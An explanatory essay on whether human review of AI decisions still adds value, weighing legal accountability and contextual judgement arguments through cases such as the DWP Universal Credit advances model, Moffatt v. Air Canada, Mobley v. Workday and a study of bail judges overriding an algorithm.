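# Does a human reviewer still add value as AI systems improve? The accountability, judgement and responsibility arguments

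## What a human reviewer does and why the role exists

Human review of AI means having a person, the reviewer, examine an AI system's output in an individual case, with the power to accept or change it. A reviewer's departure from the output, whether right or wrong, is called an override. Hospitals, banks, armies and government offices all use some form of human review, often because of legal pressure. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. People disagree about whether the reviewer still adds anything once the system has become good at the job.

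### One decision

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A DWP employee reviews all the available information on each high-risk request and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score. The department also mixes in a control group of other requests, so the employee does not know whether the model flagged a particular one.

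DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the same system's fairness, calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard". Caseworkers can prevent wrongful refusals, but they can't stop all wrongful payments, because requests that neither the model nor another fraud control flags go through automatically. Staff also refuse few requests. In a December 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP said they had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, a direct saving of less than £5 million.

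IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes the department's trial of another model, which picks existing claims for review. The department again says that staff will make all decisions. A month earlier, in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), it said that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible, since sending a case to a caseworker is not the same as opening an investigation, but this depends heavily on the word "directly".

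### In the loop, on the loop, fully automated

The caseworker who handles a high-risk request is a human in the loop, which means a person must approve, change or reject the system's output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A fully automated system has nobody in either role, which engineers call human out of the loop, or off the loop. As the advances show, the same system can have a human in the loop for some cases and be fully automated for others.

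Whether a person can review an AI system's decisions often depends on how much time is available. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends having a person evaluate each proposal when actions are discrete and far apart in time, as in trajectory planning, because the evaluation takes time. Full automation may suit a craft that cannot stay in regular contact with an operator.

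Lawyers sometimes define the role differently. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), the most detailed legal study of the role, counts anyone involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm as "in the loop", including some people whom others would place on the loop. The definition doesn't require the person to be useful. Someone who approves every output unread is still in the loop, even though this is rubber-stamping, meaning approval without an examination that could have changed the result. Crootof, Kaminski and Price chose this definition because laws so often put people in this position.

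### Where the phrase came from

The original loop was a control circuit in which a sensor reads the state of a machine, a controller works out a correction, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor reads the new state. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied remote operation and automation, described what happens when a person joins such a circuit from outside. In his definition, quoted in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), the operator programs the computer now and then and continually receives information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. Researchers on aviation and other automated systems took up the same concern, and the phrase acquired a second sense, in which an operator "out of the loop" had lost track of what the machine was doing.

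Writers on autonomous weapons use "the loop" to grade how much a weapon may do without a person. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon has a person who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. In machine learning, the human in the loop helps to train the model. Workers label the examples it learns from, and email users help to train a spam filter when they mark messages as spam.

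Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these lineages have converged on the ordinary user of an AI agent, who must prevent harm, authorise consequential actions and supply data for further training, all at once. The DWP caseworker's role is similar. The caseworker can stop a wrongful refusal and authorises the payment, and when the department measures the model, it counts a referral as correct if the caseworker declines the request. Because the model is measured against caseworkers' decisions, it would look right every time if they simply agreed with it, which is one good reason to hide the score from them.

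*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "human in the loop" of a decision system is not really in a loop. In a control loop, instructions flow back to the thing that the sensors measure, whereas a decision system takes information from many places and its outcome does not normally return to them. The paper calls the phrase the AI equivalent of greenwashing, a comforting label that leaves out what the person can see, when they can act and whether it makes any difference. The Advances model does have a slow return path, since it learns from the outcomes of past requests. But this learning may improve next year's scores without protecting today's claimant, and the label does not distinguish between the two.

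### Nine jobs under one name

What, then, do lawmakers want the person to do? Crootof and colleagues found that they rarely say, and set out nine possible roles:

- Corrective: fix factual errors, fit the output to unusual circumstances, or counteract bias.
- Resilience: take over or shut the system down when it fails, as a pilot does when an autopilot puts the plane into a dive.
- Justificatory: give reasons for the decision, so that the people it affects can accept or contest it.
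- Dignitary: treat the person concerned as a person and not as a bundle of data.
- Accountability: bear the liability or censure.
- Stand-in: serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
- Friction: slow things down, for instance by approving high-frequency trades one at a time.
- "Warm body": keep a human job in existence.
- Interface: help people to use the system, as a tax adviser does who enters a client's details and explains the result.

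One person often fills several of these roles, which require different powers. Someone who corrects results must be able to change them. Someone who only explains results needs to know how the system reached them, but doesn't need the authority to change them. According to the article, someone whose role is to absorb blame may only need to be present, without any power.

The roles can also conflict. Hiding the score from the DWP caseworker helps with correction by guarding against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. But it also limits justification, because the caseworker can explain why they declined a request but not why it was referred to them. Review also adds friction. The department puts the median delay for referred requests that staff then approve at one day, which is a hardship for an honest claimant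 with no money, though someone worried about hasty refusals might see it as a benefit.

Correcting bias is the role that suits a caseworker least. When DWP analysed a year of data, it found that the model referred non-UK nationals for checks at a higher rate than UK nationals, even though caseworkers rejected referred requests from the two groups at equivalent rates. No caseworker could have seen this pattern from one file, and approving a request could not undo the extra checking. Statisticians needed the whole year's cases to find it, and the department responded by planning to retrain the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which addresses patterns across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

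Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a strong reason to say that they catch errors, and sometimes they do catch them. Crootof and colleagues warn that when people present a "warm body" argument, which is about protecting jobs, as an argument about correcting errors, lawmakers overlook the option of demanding a better algorithm.

### Liability, accountability and moral responsibility

The article describes the accountability role as ensuring that someone is "legally liable, morally responsible, or otherwise accountable", but these are three different conditions. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or be punished for it. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Moral responsibility means that it is fitting to blame or praise someone, or to demand their reasons, whatever the law says.

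Suppose a caseworker wrongly declines an advance and a family goes a week without money for food. The department is accountable because it must defend the decision if the claimant appeals, and its officials may also have to explain the system to a parliamentary committee. It can be accountable even if no court would award the family compensation. Whether the caseworker deserves blame depends on how they handled the case. A caseworker who declined the advance without opening the file deserves plenty of blame, even if nobody ever finds out, but one who studied the file carefully and was misled by a faulty record may deserve none.

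Naming a reviewer can therefore satisfy one of these demands and fail another. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately answer for a decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. A reviewer who lacks these risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Gaube and colleagues similarly complain that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

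### Why better AI sharpens the question

Human review is easiest to justify when the automated system is often wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many recipients did not check and, if no answer came, began to take money from their tax refunds and wages, with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93% of these findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part, which is still very high but much lower. Almost any attentive reviewer will help when a system makes that many errors, though the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure the reviewers' skill exactly.

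Review helps less as the system improves, because reviewers also overturn some correct outputs. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns, review reduces the total number of errors only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. Suppose a reviewer corrects half the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct outputs. If the system errs in 10% of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 50 decisions and spoils 18. If it errs in 1%, the same reviewer corrects 5 and spoils about 20. The break-even point is an error rate just under 4%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and preventing one catastrophe may outweigh many spoiled decisions, but the benefit of review still shrinks as errors become rarer. A survey of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues,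 cited by Wilson and colleagues, found a similar pattern, in which combining people with AI tended to reduce performance where the AI was the better judge and improve it where it was not.

The reviewer's catch rate also changes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that checking a single risk score is much simpler than checking an agent that takes many steps, uses other software and generates material faster than anyone can meaningfully read it. So the errors that remain may be both rarer and harder to find.

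These calculations don't address the objection of a claimant who thinks that a person owes them an explanation. Crootof and colleagues suggest that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately than a judge, dignity and the need for reasons might still favour keeping the judge. Those reasons don't apply when an automated defence shoots down an incoming missile, which has no claim to a human decision. Better AI could still weaken some of these arguments. If a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, the error rate is irrelevant. But if the human matters because they listen to unusual circumstances or give people a way to object, a machine that did those things well would weaken the case for keeping them. The accountability argument similarly depends on whether the purpose is to discourage mistakes or to give people an answer that they are due.

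Defenders of human review argue that someone must be legally accountable for a decision, judge the particular case, and take moral responsibility for the result. Critics reply that reviewers end up approving the AI's output without properly checking it. Some critics would rely instead on institutional oversight, which means approval before use, testing, audits and answerable managers. Others argue that capable systems do better without a reviewer. Much of the disagreement is about whether reviewers catch errors, whether an AI with a reviewer does better than the AI alone, and who takes the blame when a reviewed decision goes wrong.

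## The legal accountability argument

Courts and regulators enforce the law by ordering people to pay damages, fining them, sending them to prison or taking away their licence to practise. None of these measures works on an AI system. It has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, so nobody can sue it. It also has no assets and no licence to lose. Defenders of human review conclude that an identifiable person must be legally answerable for each consequential decision, and that the reviewer is the obvious candidate.

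The difficulty is that companies and many public bodies also count as a "person" in law. They can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. The premises therefore show that some legal person has to answer for the decision, but this could be the company that uses the system or the one that built it. To conclude that a reviewer is needed, the argument needs an extra premise, that a human being who examined the case supplies something the organisation can't.

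Lawmakers could make AI systems legal persons, as they did with companies. That wouldn't help an injured claimant much unless somebody funded or insured the system, in which case the claimant would in effect be collecting from the funder or insurer.

### What a named reviewer supplies

A named reviewer can owe a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone. A radiologist who signs a report owes one to the patient, even if software wrote the first draft. If the report misses a tumour, a court can use settled practice to judge what a competent radiologist would have done with the same scan. The standard for a competent diagnostic model is much less clear. But reviewers don't automatically owe this duty. English courts have generally held that officials who decide benefit claims owe claimants no duty of care, and have left them to appeal instead.

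The reviewer can also record their reasons when they make the decision. Those reasons are more useful to a court than ones a lawyer composes two years later, when everyone knows what needs defending. If the record is thin, a cross-examiner can ask the reviewer what they read, how long they spent on the file and when they last rejected a recommendation. Someone could ask a language model the same questions, but its answers would be new outputs that might not describe how it reached the original one.

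A doctor, lawyer or engineer who recklessly approves something may also be suspended or lose their licence to practise, under rules that differ by profession. They bear this penalty personally, whereas an employer normally pays the damages for its staff's negligence at work, and an insurer may cover the employer.

Reviewers can rarely pay compensation themselves. Few benefits caseworkers, for example, could compensate even a handful of families. A claimant who wants compensation would therefore sue the organisation, whether or not a reviewer had signed anything.

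### Liability with nobody in the loop

The most serious problem for the argument is that organisations already answer for automated outputs that no employee reviewed. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy ruled this out, and the airline refused the refund.

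Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

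The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care because of their ordinary commercial relationship, and that it was careless because it had not taken reasonable steps to make the chatbot accurate. Liability therefore depended on how the company had managed its system, and Rivers did not need to identify an employee who had approved the chatbot's reply.

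The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* carries limited weight. A few days after it came out, the legal scholar Steve Hedley described it on a mailing list as "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially (Hedley 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The airline also never explained why it shouldn't be liable. A case would be harder if the company had tested its system carefully and the system still did something nobody could have expected. Negligence law might then leave the injured person without compensation.

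Product liability law covers some of that gap because the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a claimant must show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. Lawyers disputed whether the 1985 directive that it replaces covered software. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law, and the rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after that date. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

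Under the directive, if a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could therefore claim from the developer even if a doctor had carelessly approved the output. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. It doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination alone, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt and won't help a job applicant unfairly rejected by a screening tool.

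Applicants have to rely on discrimination law, where some legislators are stopping employers from using automation as an excuse. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 employers in Connecticut have been unable to use their reliance on automated hiring technology as a defence to a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account. Such testing is a form of institutional oversight that doesn't depend on anyone having reviewed the individual application.

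### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns whether the software's vendor can also be held liable. Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's tools, and that all of them rejected him. He is Black and over forty, has anxiety and depression, and alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Recruiters don't usually work at that hour, so the timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that no person reviewed the application.

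In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday argued that the discrimination statutes didn't apply to it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the federal claims in July 2024. The statutes define an "employer" to include the employer's agents, and she held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent. Employers can't escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to a third party, and the third party can be liable as well.

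Lin's reasoning depends on whether the software takes part in the hiring decision. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, recounts Lin's comparison with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. On this view, the vendor is responsible for what its AI does and the employer for the criteria it chose.

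The same ruling shows that liability can be harder to establish without a human decision-maker when a claim depends on intent. Lin let the claims of disparate impact continue, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group regardless of intent. But she found that Mobley had failed to allege that Workday intended employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. A claim that depends on intent requires a court to examine somebody's state of mind. The court can examine that of a recruiter who made the decision, but if software made it, the court has to look at whoever built, chose or configured the software, and those people may never have thought about the applicant. A reviewer therefore adds value by giving the court a relevant state of mind to examine, at least for the minority of claims that depend on intent.

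In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action open to other applicants over forty, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 Lin mostly refused to throw out new claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One of these is that the software picks up on proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history. She struck out a new theory that Workday was itself a direct employer, as the law firm Duane Morris notes in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

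On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse permission for a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments, which the court will hear on 9 March 2027. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent.

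Workday cites the human reviewers as a reason why thousands of applicants can't sue together. If this argument succeeds, each applicant may have to find out what a particular recruiter did with a particular score, and few will think that worth the cost. A human reviewer can therefore make it harder for a large group to hold the vendor to account, even though the reviewer can give a single claimant someone to question.

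Others would divide liability along the supply chain. Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that organisations using AI shouldn't bear risks that developers created and never properly explained to them (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). She added that American insurers were asking their regulators for permission to exclude widespread AI-related liabilities because they couldn't quantify the risk. If regulators agree, a company could be clearly liable and still unable to pay. This is a problem for the objection, but adding a reviewer wouldn't solve it, because the reviewer would have even less money than the company.

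### What damages leave out

Defenders of human review reply that the right to sue is a poor substitute for having a person check the decision. Moffatt waited 15 months for the money. Mobley sued in 2023, and in 2027 the court will still be deciding who can be part of the case. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, told the same committee that preventing harm is much better than relying on complaints afterwards. She said that UK police had used facial recognition widely, yet it had led to only one court case, because judicial review is slow and expensive.

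A claimant can also win damages without learning why the system failed, as Moffatt did when Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. And ordering a company to pay C$812 doesn't penalise whoever put the chatbot on the website without testing it properly.

These shortcomings are real, but a reviewer isn't the remedy for all of them. An organisation can give reasons for a decision that nobody reviewed if it kept a record of the rules and data that produced it. Professional discipline does need a person, because a chatbot can't be struck off a register, but that person could be the manager who approved the system for use. A reviewer who gives reasons may also have no power to act on them. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but Moffatt still had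 to go to the tribunal for a refund.

A reviewer who sees a case before the decision takes effect can stop it, which neither a court nor a manager looking at quarterly figures can do. But this benefit comes from the reviewer's role in correcting errors, and if reviewers catch very few, adding the threat of a lawsuit won't make the check worth much.

### Who has the records

To be accountable for a decision, a party must be able to explain it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Jankov and Piernot, argues that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A decision may pass through a foundation model, a cloud service, a software vendor's product and the user's own business rules, each controlled by a different company. Business systems often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved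 documents, the thresholds or the later processing. Vendors also update their models, so a company that investigates a complaint in autumn may no longer be able to run the system it tested in spring.

In the Workday case, for example, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. She also refused them the company's bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that attorney-client privilege protected this data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom reports that in July the court found that Workday didn't possess the applicant data either. That data sits on Workday's servers, but in separate password-protected accounts that the company's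 contracts bar it from freely accessing.

The employers have the applications and their own settings, and the vendor has the model and its tests, so neither can reconstruct a rejection alone. The applicants have almost none of this information. In the age discrimination case against Workday, the company now says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

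A recruiter's signature adds most when the recruiter also records their own reasons for the decision. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's CV with the job posting and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. A recruiter who rejects someone with a "low" match can testify that they saw the rating, and perhaps that they read the CV and agreed, but they can't explain how the software arrived at it. If they wrote down their own reasons from the CV, the applicant can dispute those reasons without relying on the vendor's records. If they just clicked "reject", the signature shows only who clicked and when, and it may even do harm by making the file look more complete than it is.

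Giving the reviewer more influence doesn't necessarily make the decision easier to trace. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) compares people who can only stop a system, people who make one choice at the end, and people who work back and forth with it throughout. With one choice at the end, it's fairly easy to tell what the person did. With continual exchange, the person can steer the result and notice problems earlier, but their contribution is harder to identify because the person and the system keep influencing each other. The paper calls this trade-off between influence and traceability unavoidable. That seems too strong in practice, since saved drafts would often show who introduced an error, even if they couldn't show what would have happened otherwise.

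Courts have other ways to deal with missing records. When Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, the Civil Resolution Tribunal drew an adverse inference (it assumed the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline) and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 a flight. The revised Product Liability Directive goes further by letting a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and requiring the court to presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. When technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, a claimant can have it presumed by showing that it is likely.

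Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from asbestos cases. In 2006 the House of Lords allowed workers with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, to claim from each employer that had exposed them, in proportion to its share of the risk, even though nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. Parliament soon made each employer liable for the whole amount instead. A court could similarly divide the cost of an AI failure among the developer, the vendor and the user without working out whose contribution caused it.

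These rules give companies a financial reason to keep good logs, and they work without a human reviewer. But claimants have to know that AI was involved. Lefley, a witness to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, pointed out that people in the UK have a right to information about automated decisions, but no equivalent right when AI feeds into a process that includes a human. Adding a reviewer can therefore remove the notice that would have allowed someone to complain about the AI.

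The legal argument shows only that someone must be answerable for a decision. That party needs legal personality, money or a licence to lose, and enough control over the system and its records to explain the decision and change the next one. An employer or a developer can meet these conditions without reviewing each case, though it may take a law to make them keep and share the records. A caseworker who sees only a recommendation fails most of the conditions, even if they sign the decision. The law strictly requires a person to review each case only where a statute or a professional rule reserves the decision for a human, and that rule still has to be justified.

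## The contextual judgement argument

A common argument for leaving a decision to a human is that rules and models use general patterns, while a person can judge the individual case. American courts have relied on this idea. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin let judges consult risk scores at sentencing because the judges kept discretion over how to use them. The Wisconsin court said that judges should exercise that discretion "with respect to each individual defendant".

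"Judgement" has two senses here. In the informational sense, the reviewer knows something relevant that the system doesn't, such as a fact missing from the file. In the normative sense, someone must decide whether a general rule should apply to this case, even when everybody agrees on the facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly says that we may want a judge to be able to override an algorithm because the data contain errors or the case is unusual, but that we may also prefer a human decision for moral reasons or because we see it as more legitimate. Better data could remove the need for overrides of the first kind, but not the moral reasons or the concern for legitimacy.

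### The broken leg

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of clinicians, who drew on everything they knew about a patient, with those of statistical formulas. To show when a person should overrule a formula, he imagined one that gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, and anyone sensible would lower the estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the researcher's sample.

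The example works because anyone can verify a broken leg, and a broken leg almost certainly rules out a trip to the cinema. Most of what a clinician notices is much less conclusive. A patient may seem evasive or a defendant may seem sorry, but how far either should change a prediction is hard to say. Meehl worried that clinicians would treat too many cases as exceptions like the broken leg. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he reviewed, the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians.

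Gordon Allport, another psychologist, had made a more basic objection in the 1940s. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He was right that the figure may change once you know more about the person. But someone who knows nothing more has no better number to use, so the objection helps a reviewer only if the reviewer has learned more about the person.

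Medicine has a realistic version of the broken leg example. *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, from the University of Illinois Chicago, describes patients whose diabetes is out of control because they have lost their health insurance and can't afford their medication. A doctor who just raises the dose is following the protocol, but the plan won't work for these patients.

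Suppose an AI system drafts a diabetes treatment plan from a patient's record. The record shows her prescription and rising blood-sugar readings. It doesn't show that she lost her job in March and now takes her tablets every other day to make them last. On the recorded facts, a higher dose looks right. A doctor who asks why the readings have risen learns about the job, and can switch her to a cheaper drug or help her apply for assistance. The doctor's whole advantage comes from asking that question, which doesn't require more expertise in diabetes. If the doctor added the answer to the record, the system might well suggest the same plan as the doctor.

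But doctors often don't ask about a patient's circumstances. For *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010) sent actors posing as patients to more than 100 physicians, who didn't know which visits were part of the study. The physicians planned error-free care in 73% of the uncomplicated visits, 22% of those where something in the patient's circumstances should have changed the plan, and 9% of those where there was a medical complication as well. Weiner later estimated in *Contextualizing Care* that about half of contextual factors go unaddressed.

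These physicians weren't reviewing AI output, and a doctor who sees an AI's draft plan first might ask more questions or fewer. A reviewer who never meets the patient and reads only the record the system has already read can't find a fact missing from it.

### What bail judges added

American bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who receive an algorithm's recommendation before they decide. The law there lets them consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. They aren't supposed to weigh punishment or mercy, so the study tests the informational claim almost in isolation.

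The algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and previous convictions. The judge sees the result in a report that also contains information the algorithm doesn't use, including a description of the charges, whether the defendant is homeless, and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Economists call this private information. The study covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

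It would be unfair to compare the judges' raw misconduct rates with the algorithm's, because someone who releases more people may be taking on riskier ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct rate to expect among the 80% whom the algorithm scored as safest. Their measure is

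Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the judge's release rate),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A positive value means that the judge's discretion made the decisions less accurate. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because they are more lenient, and who agrees with it about which defendants are riskier, scores zero.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The court's shift system helps because it assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their results nearly showed how that whole group would behave. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if every defendant in the group went free.

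Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though this figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The estimates imply that releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people the judges released. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same 90% and 10%.

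The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it uses, which suggests that they made better use of the private information. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience and a law degree made no clear difference.

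Some bail cases do have "broken legs", facts that justify overriding the algorithm, and a few judges can spot them. But a rule that allows overrides allows them for every judge. Reserving the power for the best judges would also be hard. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases did help to predict their performance in the second half, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best ones reliably. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that 62 judges is a small sample for drawing conclusions about what the better ones do differently.

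The study also provides little evidence about what judges could learn by talking to people. These judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. They were more like an official reading a file with a recommendation at the top than a doctor asking a patient about insurance.

Holding the judges to account didn't make them more accurate either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

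### When the system can read the whole file

The bail algorithm uses a short list of facts. Current AI systems can also process doctors' notes, letters, photographs and conversations, which removes much of the reviewer's informational advantage. Meehl's formula could not account for the broken leg because nobody had entered it and the formula had no data on how broken legs affect cinema visits. A language model's training text includes a great deal about broken legs, so if the injury is mentioned anywhere in the file, the model can infer how it affects the professor's plans without data on a similar case.

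An AI system can also ask questions. It could ask every diabetic patient before an appointment whether they are taking their tablets and can afford them, which many of the physicians in Weiner's study did not do. Some patients will tell their long-time doctor things they would never tell a machine, while others may find it easier to admit to a machine that they are short of money. A benefit claimant who suspects that the system is looking for fraud will probably volunteer very little.

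Even when a person knows something the system doesn't, it may be better to add that fact to the system's inputs and run it again than to let the person decide. A nurse who reports that a patient has stopped taking her tablets is useful as a source of information, but that role doesn't require the power to change the output.

### Deciding whether the rule should apply

Suppose appeals against a benefit decision must arrive within a month, and one arrives two days late because the claimant was at the hospital with her dying father. She encloses a letter from the hospital, the system reads it, and nobody disputes the facts. Someone still has to decide whether to hold her to the deadline, and more information about her won't settle that.

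In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, "without comparison to or generalization from previous cases". A predictive model learns from previous cases and gives the same output for everyone with the same inputs. Adding inputs makes the groups of people who share them smaller, perhaps as small as one person each, but the model still bases its prediction for that person on other people's cases.

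The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who thought that laws have to be general but human conduct is too varied for any general rule to be right every time. When a law gives the wrong result in a particular case, he suggested correcting it by asking what the lawmaker would have said if they had known about the case. He called this correction equity. In England, the Court of Chancery developed partly to help people for whom the ordinary courts' rules gave harsh results, and equity became a separate body of law.

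Administrative law applies a similar idea to officials with discretion. English law lets them adopt a policy as long as they still listen to anyone with something new to say. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but the government refused it investment grants because each cylinder cost less than £25. The company lost in the House of Lords in 1970 because officials had considered its argument and didn't have to accept it. The law therefore gave British Oxygen a chance of an exception, but that chance would have been worthless if nobody could make one.

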